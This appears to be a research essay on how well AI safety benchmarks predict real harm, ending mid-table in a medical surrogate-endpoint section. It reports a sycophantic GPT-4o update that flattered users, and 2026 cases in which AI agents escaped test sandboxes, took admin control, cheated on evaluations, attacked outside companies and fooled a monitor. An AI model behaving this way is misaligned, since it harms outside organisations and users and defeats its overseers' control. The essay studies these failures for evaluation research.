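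The copyright items differed most from the rest, which is plausible because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training, whereas refusing to help with a cyberattack depends more on safety training. Copyright items make up 100 of the 398 in the analysis, so they can easily distort a comparison. For example, a model that passed all the copyright items and 56% of the others would score about 67%, the same as a model that failed all the copyright items and passed 90% of the others. Yet the second model would comply with less than a quarter as many of the other harmful requests as the first.

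Removing the copyright items reduced the problem but did not solve it. Assuming separate tendencies for direct and embedded requests still predicted the results slightly better than assuming a single tendency. HELM grades HarmBench with two language models as judges, and these findings might differ with HarmBench's original grading program.

### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks might mostly measure how capable a model is, rather than one common kind of safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score. Developers could therefore report better safety scores when their models had only become more capable.

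A safety score that mostly measures capability might still predict harm, but it adds little information for someone who already knows how capable each model is. The discriminant check can detect this redundancy, but the convergent check can't, because two safety tests that both measure capability will agree with each other.

Later research supports the warning for some tests but not for others. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but the average difference in strength was only 0.04. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. This is partly because one of the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons and treats correct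 answers as unsafe. More knowledgeable models tend to answer more of its questions correctly. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its score doesn't show whether it could have answered them correctly.

In the audit of agent benchmarks, the correlation between safety scores and capability depended on the metric. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.76 using the F1 score but 0.16 using the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

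The relation between capability and safety also depended on which models were included. One test gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Capability was measured by a combined score from two knowledge tests. Among 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. For resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the group grew from 21 to 41 models. Among models of similar capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail results and more than half in the jailbreak results. The blackmail and jailbreak tests therefore measure something besides capability.

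### When tests are right to disagree

The limit on a applies only if both scores are supposed to predict the same harm. Suppose one test perfectly predicts how often models leak private data, and another perfectly predicts how often they help people make bombs. If the two harms are unrelated, the scores will be uncorrelated even though both tests are accurate. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as evidence that safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several separate parts. The agent-safety audit gives a similar reason for expecting disagreement, and criticizes only the use of one score as a substitute for another.

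The clearest example of disagreement involves *over-refusal*, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, with both scored so that higher is better. Models that refuse dangerous requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Two scores with this correlation can't both correlate above 0.54 with the same harm, but that isn't a problem here, because helping an attacker and turning away someone who needs medical advice are different harms.

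If this defence is right, tests of the same narrow behaviour should agree. AgentHarm and a set of jailbreak prompts both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. After adjusting for capability, the audit found a correlation of 0.72 between them across 19 models, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. But the gender-bias tests agreed poorly even though they had a common target, so different targets probably explain only some of the disagreement.

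If tests measure different harms, their designers need to define those harms clearly. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) had definitions or measures based on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their severity levels.

Anyone who wants a single safety ranking also has to decide how much each harm counts. Yu and colleagues weight failure rates by how common each request is. In the WildChat figures they used, 5.93% of queries involved sexual content and 0.05% involved self-harm. Suppose model A wrongly answers 1% of self-harm requests and 20% of sexual ones, while model B wrongly answers 20% of self-harm requests and 10% of sexual ones. A simple average favours A, with a failure rate of 10.5% compared with 15%. Weighting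 favours B, which gives about 600 bad answers per 100,000 queries compared with nearly 1,200 for A. But B gives 10 bad answers about self-harm per 100,000 queries and A gives 0.5, so someone worried about deaths should probably still choose A.

Weighting therefore needs to account for severity as well as frequency, which Yu and colleagues attempt for copyright. On HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of jailbreak prompts that asked for protected text. They multiply this rate by the share of queries that are jailbreaks (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical court award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they present only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They assume that every jailbreak asks for copyrighted text, because they had no figure for the real share.

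The calculation also averages the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the rare, very large ones. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is roughly $180,000 a year.

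## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Two measures can agree and both miss the same problem. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, got favourable results in both OpenAI's own tests and a trial with real users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its release because the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

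### What OpenAI tested and what it saw

Most of what outsiders know comes from two OpenAI accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared days after the release, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal that trained the model to write replies more like those users had given a thumbs-up and less like those they had given a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

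Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of things like mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

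The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, but neither account gives the number who talked to the new version or the number it harmed.

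### Three explanations of the failure

One explanation, which the record clearly supports, is that OpenAI didn't measure the harm. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions.

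OpenAI overruled a warning, but the warning was a vague sense that the model had changed. Nobody had estimated how often the model encouraged a bad decision, so it is true only in a weak sense that OpenAI measured the harm and decided that other things mattered more.

The harmful behaviour itself may also have raised the proxy. People may give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them, so a more sycophantic model would get better ratings. OpenAI said user feedback "likely" amplified the problem, but it called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the new reward signal. The explanation is probable, and later experiments make it more so.

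These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If the only problem was a missing test, OpenAI could add one. If sycophancy also raises approval, a larger A/B test would have made things worse by making OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to check it, so the check couldn't reveal a fault in the ratings.

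### Goodhart's law as a statistical effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. Someone who picks the candidate with the highest M is picking partly for a high G and partly for a large error in its favour.

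Suppose a company has nine candidate updates. Each has a true benefit of 1, 2 or 3 points and an approval score that is 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high.

| True benefit | Score with error −2 | Score with error 0 | Score with error +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The errors average zero across all nine candidates, but the winner, with a score of 5, has an error of +2. The four candidates that score at least 3 have an average score 1.75 points above the average for all nine. Only 0.25 points of that difference come from greater benefit, and the other 1.5 points are error.

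Choosing by score still helps in this example, but by less than the difference in scores. The same is true if benefit and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of any difference in score is then a real difference in benefit, so a higher score always means a higher expected benefit.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as they are for wealth but not for height. The highest of many scores is then probably due to one enormous error and depends little on the candidate's true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for errors that are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of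 the selected candidates returns to the average for all candidates, so choosing by score becomes no better than choosing at random. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates instead grows without limit.

Heavy-tailed errors can even make the score misleading among the top candidates. Suppose each score is the sum of a true benefit between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, and only candidates that score above 10 remain. A candidate with a benefit of 1 needs an error above 9 to remain, and one with a benefit of 0 needs an error above 10. Under a power law with an exponent of 3.5, errors above a given minimum exceed it by two thirds of that minimum on average. The remaining candidates with a benefit of 1 therefore score 16 on average, and those with a benefit of 0 score 16.7.

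We don't know whether heavy tails played any part in the GPT-4o case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, programs that score replies during training, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Their result for light tails also assumes that the errors are independent of the true value. That is doubtful here, since flattery may raise approval while harming the user. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example without independence in which the true goal deteriorates faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

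El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated something closer to a chatbot's effect on its users, a recommendation algorithm whose users come to want whatever it has already shown them. The measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, when the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this toy model proves anything about real products.

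### A proxy that points the wrong way

A proxy can carry a lot of information about a harm and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a company has 100 candidate updates, of which 40 are buggy, 50 are sound and 10 are flattering. Users approve of 40% of the replies from a buggy update, 60% from a sound one and 70% from a flattering one. A sound update is worth ten points to users, and the others are worth nothing.

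Across all 100 updates, approval has a correlation of 0.64 with benefit, and it separates the buggy updates from the sound ones. But if the company always launches the update with the highest approval, it will launch a flattering one every time, whereas a random choice would do so one time in ten.

Approval also identifies the flattering updates perfectly. The mutual information between approval and whether an update is flattering is 0.47 bits, which equals the entropy of whether an update is flattering. Approval above 60% is therefore a sign of flattery here, but the company treats it as a reason to release the update. To discover this mistake, the company would have to measure flattery separately in at least some of the updates.

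*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, uses the term *extremal* Goodhart for this kind of failure, in which optimisation leads outside the range where the proxy worked. The milder disappointment in the nine-candidate example is *regressional* Goodhart. Thumbs ratings may well have worked for OpenAI while versions differed mainly in how many mistakes they made.

### Later tests of sycophancy against outcomes in users

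Several groups have since tested what sycophancy does to people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the person's actions either as justified or as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

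So the behaviour that made people less willing to repair a relationship also raised their approval, as the third explanation requires. But the study had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the gap may have come from the critical model making people feel guilty. The outcomes were also intentions, which people reported straight after the chat. The later version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment in which the effects were about the same whether people believed the advice came from a human or an AI.

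In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those given an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. At the end, satisfaction with real-life social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers found no difference in how much time people spent with others or in their emotional well-being. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

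In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about a third if they had no preference. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for one of OpenAI's remedies, letting users choose among several personalities.

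Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for this got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what users did next. But many users in the online discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) called flattery irritating, and about 1.4% of the discussion concerned something like addiction. An average approval rate could hide a small group of users who like the behaviour most and are also harmed most by it.

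The experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim each changed the behaviour of a single model. They provide good evidence that sycophancy affects people's attitudes, but they can't show whether models with worse sycophancy scores cause more serious incidents.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to weigh testers' impressions and long-term satisfaction more heavily, and to let some users try new versions early. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

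In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and reported how much less often the model's replies fell short of the company's guidelines. It reported the reduction for both deliberately difficult test conversations and real traffic, which allows a rough comparison of test scores with behaviour in use.

| Type of conversation | Undesired replies in the test, before and after | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real use |
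|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests showed the correct direction of change in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. This is weak evidence because it covers only three areas and one update. OpenAI also used the same guidelines in training and in grading, so both columns could miss anything the guidelines leave out. When clinicians judged replies themselves, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

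### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first figure at about 560,000 people and each of the others at about 1.2 million, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

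These figures describe the people who use ChatGPT and don't count how many it harmed. Someone who was already suicidal may have turned to the chatbot for help and received it, but the figures are equally compatible with ChatGPT having made many of these people worse. They don't include what happened to these users afterwards, or how common the same signs are among similar people who don't use a chatbot. They also cover a period months after the April update, so they can't show whether the signs became more common while it was live.

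These estimates are uncertain even as measures of distress. OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Because the signs are so rare, most of the people it flags could be false alarms, and it could also miss people who never mention their symptoms. The estimates still show that even an uncommon failure in such conversations could reach many vulnerable people. To estimate how many it harms, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare those who got different versions of the model.

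## AI agents' break-ins of 2026 and the evaluations before them

The harm from GPT-4o's sycophancy was hard to count because nobody followed what users did after their conversations. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack, and these break-ins are easier to count. They happened while developers and their partners were testing how well the models could hack, so the testing itself exposed outsiders to the models.

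### The known break-ins

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with some safeguards turned off, to measure the upper limit of its models' abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

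Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unauthorised message board. Because the agents shared information, the case is closer to one event than to hundreds of independent ones, although someone counting agents could record hundreds.

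OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins, all in exercises where Claude had to find hidden information on a simulated network. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and then entered a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third company and stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

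Irregular, the testing firm that ran the misconfigured exercises, also tested OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of these models had exploited a real website in a similar exercise, again because a fictional target had the same name as a real domain.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in late July. In the most serious part, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

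### What earlier tests had measured

Before July, outsiders had plenty of evidence from capability tests, which measure what a model can do when told to, but much less from propensity tests, which measure how often a model does something its instructions don't allow.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks from the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. These scores were good evidence that the models could break into a poorly defended system, but they don't show whether a model would attack a system outside its assignment. Opus 4.7 scored lowest of the four, yet in Anthropic's first three incidents it caused the impact the company considered most serious. Anthropic's models succeeded with basic methods, so extra skill may have made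 little difference.

Evidence of agents' propensity to break rules was more relevant. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary, says that METR's Frontier Risk Report of 19 May found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These findings were a warning that agents break rules to finish difficult tasks. But most ways of cheating, such as searching for hidden test answers, don't hurt anyone outside the test, so the 16% figure is weak evidence of how often agents would break into another organisation.

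Anthropic had published milder examples of the same behaviour, such as Mythos Preview using low-level system access to search for users' credentials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, according to Anthropic, that model's most concerning behaviours appeared only in monitored internal use, after an initial review. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as in the break-ins. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

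The timing of evaluations also makes prediction difficult. Anthropic's break-ins happened during its pre-release tests, so anyone trying to predict them would probably have had to rely on the scores of earlier models. OpenAI's research model was an internal prototype, and OpenAI did not build a test of the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure until after the incident.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* came closest to measuring the relevant tendency. Every model tested sometimes took actions that were out of scope or against the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The rate didn't consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI published its findings on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so they can't count as a warning to OpenAI.

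An evaluation score can be informative and still fail to prevent harm. The same post could have been a warning to AISI itself, because it describes a model that, when given an impossible task by mistake, tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure through an outside service. Four days after publication, AISI began the runs that led to its own incident, with internet access and no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI later said that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved.

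### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

OpenAI had other warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In May agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents found another route within days.

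Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. To judge how strong they were at the time, we would need to know how often similar alerts were not followed by an incident, and OpenAI's report doesn't include that information. But the discovery of 5 July was unusually specific, and was a good reason to expect that agents in the same test would try to get out again. It was a much weaker reason to expect an attack on another company.

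People who know the outcome also disagree about how surprising such events were. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that AISI's incident was "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled safeguards. One of the investigators of the OpenAI case called that incident "absolutely wild" on Planned Obsolescence. Neither judgement can replace a forecast made before the event, like those Williams and colleagues filed for GPT-5.4.

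A single run is weak evidence of how a model will behave, as Anthropic's first interpretation of its own cases shows. In July, the company noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. It called this "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately" but warned against drawing firm conclusions. Researchers later restarted that model from various points in the same run, and it continued the attack in most of the new attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

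### When the test is the exposure

Exposure usually means use by customers, but here it has to include test runs, which lacked many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's new propensity test, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when researchers added the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT. Differences between models were much smaller than that in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A comparison of two models with different safeguards could therefore mostly reflect the safeguards.

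The task mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

So task difficulty was highly informative about where agents would break the rules, and a propensity test with only solvable tasks could miss most of the rule-breaking. But impossible tasks don't fully explain it, because some of AISI's agents exceeded their instructions even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

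The break-in rate Anthropic found depends heavily on which runs are counted. Its first search found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or 4.3 per 100,000. The later search found seven among about 481 million transcripts, or 1.5 per 100 million, a rate about 2,900 times lower. The rate fell because the second search covered many training runs and ordinary evaluations that gave Claude little or no opportunity to break into anything, not because the model had become safer. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had instructions to hack, a working internet connection and no permitted way to finish. Anthropic didn't publish that number. In four of the seven runs, Claude attacked the same company in the same exercise, so the seven aren't independent events.

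Even a well-designed simulation may give the wrong rate of harmful actions, and evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better when the target is real. But Mythos 5 also described the real internet as a simulation during its break-in, so this possibility offers little reassurance.

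### UK AISI's measurements

AISI's *Incident Report* is unusual because it gives both the number of events and the number of runs. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
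| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

This behaviour occurred in about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to it and all runs were independent, a difference at least this large would happen about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public, so its count might have been lower without that agent.

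AISI then built a simulation in which agents could not affect real people. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were out of scope, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

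OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models' behaviour in the opposite order from AISI's. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes it as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra was also better at hacking, and OpenAI reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws.

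Both results could be correct. OpenAI simulated everyday work, in which an agent rarely has a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's scenario gave the agent an opportunity to attack. Astra might behave better on ordinary tasks and worse on the few that offer such an opportunity. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, although it was flagged less often overall.

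#### Testing the two results against real use

Astra should cause 4.6 times as many serious events as Sol for the same amount of use according to AISI's figures, but about half as many according to OpenAI's. Suppose both models do the same number of similar tasks with the same safeguards, and investigators confirm ten independent events between them. Astra's expected share of those events is 82% if AISI's ratio holds in use and 32% if OpenAI's does. An analyst who chooses AISI's ratio if Astra caused at least six of the ten, and OpenAI's otherwise, would be right 98% of the time if AISI's ratio holds and 94% of the time if OpenAI's does.

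Ten events are enough only because the two ratios differ about tenfold. If a serious event happens once in a million tasks, the analyst needs records of about ten million tasks to find ten. The real ratio might also lie between the two, which would take more events to establish. Investigators would also need to recognise the events. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

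### Why comparing developers fails

A simpler test would compare developers. Give each one a safety score, record whether its models have broken into an outside system, and see whether the developers with better scores avoided it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a break-in on record, so a comparison of the two has no variation to explain. The probability of the outcome is one, and its entropy is

H(Y) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0.

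With no uncertainty to remove, even a perfect test would be no more informative than a coin toss.

Adding a third developer with no reported break-in would raise the entropy to 0.92 bits, but it wouldn't help much, because a score unrelated to harm would still rank that developer first one time in three. The developer may also not have looked for break-ins. Before July 2026, Anthropic would have counted as a developer without one. It found its cases by searching old records, and the two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed anything. Its first search, which used an AI agent to review the transcripts quickly, missed the fourth case.

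Developers also share testing firms, and exercises misconfigured by one of them, Irregular, led to break-ins by both companies' models. A safety score for the models can't predict which testing firm will leave a connection open.

Counting incidents restores some variation, but only if the counts are reported with exposure, such as the number of agent runs. Suppose two developers have one break-in each, the first in one million agent runs and the second in ten million. The first developer's estimated rate is ten times higher, but this is weak evidence of a difference. If the true rates were equal, at least one of the two break-ins would occur in the first developer's runs 17% of the time.

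The most useful records would cover each model separately, including models with no incidents. Each month, a developer would report how many agent runs it had in training, tests, internal work and customer use, how many of them had internet access, and which safeguards were on. It would also count confirmed out-of-scope actions by severity, using a fixed definition, and state how many runs it had searched for them and by what method. An analyst could then relate the rate of these actions to each model's score while holding the conditions constant. METR has called on companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

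### Models that nobody released

Studies that compare test scores with outcomes in use lose some of their most useful observations when developers withhold models that test badly. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the tests were right, withholding the model may have prevented serious incidents, but nobody will see how it would have behaved with customers. The more often developers act on a test, the fewer bad scores remain in such studies.

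Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. Let X be a safety score and Y a measure of how rarely a model causes harm, both on a scale with a standard deviation of one across all candidate models. If their correlation is r, then

Y = rX + E,

where E has a variance of 1 − r². Suppose the developer releases models on the basis of X alone, and this reduces the standard deviation of X to u. If the line is straight and E has the same spread at every score, the slope r and the variance of E don't change. Among released models, the covariance of X and Y is ru² and the variance of Y is r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

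r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For a correlation of 0.6 and a spread reduced to 40%,

r′ = 0.24 / √(0.64 + 0.0576) ≈ 0.29.

The test separates safer candidates from riskier ones exactly as well as before, but it looks much weaker because the released models have similar scores. The weaker correlation is also much harder to detect, because a study would need about 93 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29 at the usual 5% level, compared with about 20 for a correlation of 0.6.

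How much this matters depends on how strict the developer is. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, releasing only the best ones has the following effect.

| Candidates released | Spread of scores that remains | Correlation among released models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.60 |
| Best 90% | 84% | 0.53 |
| Best half | 60% | 0.41 |
| Best tenth | 41% | 0.29 |

Reducing the spread to 40% therefore means rejecting about nine candidates in ten. Developers have publicly withheld a far smaller share of their models. But they also test and retrain many internal versions before choosing one, and if those count as candidates, the selection could be quite strict.

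A weak correlation among released models is thus compatible with a useful test, but it is also what a useless test would produce. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need the scores of rejected candidates, which would reveal how much the release decision had reduced the spread. The formula can then be run backwards to estimate the correlation across all candidates:

r = r′ / √(u² + r′²(1 − u²)).

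This correction assumes that the relation between score and harm among released models continues in a straight line to the rejected ones. It would fail if harm rose sharply below some score and every released model scored above it. The released models might then show no relation between score and harm, even though the test had kept the dangerous models from being released. The correction would also be wrong if developers had rejected models partly because of information that the score doesn't include, such as testers' impressions.

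A developer can observe some of the missing outcomes by using a withheld model internally under close monitoring. The results would need adjusting because employees' tasks differ from customers' tasks. Internal use also puts outsiders at risk if the model's agents can reach systems outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

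## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and recalls of AI medical devices

A score can predict harm among existing models and still mislead a developer who changes the next model to improve the score. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because drug trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size, instead of deaths, which would take years to count. One surrogate, the number of irregular heartbeats, failed badly.

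### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its participants were survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

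The researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats went away. They went away in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo, so everyone in the drug group had already improved on the surrogate.

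The results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months were as follows.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
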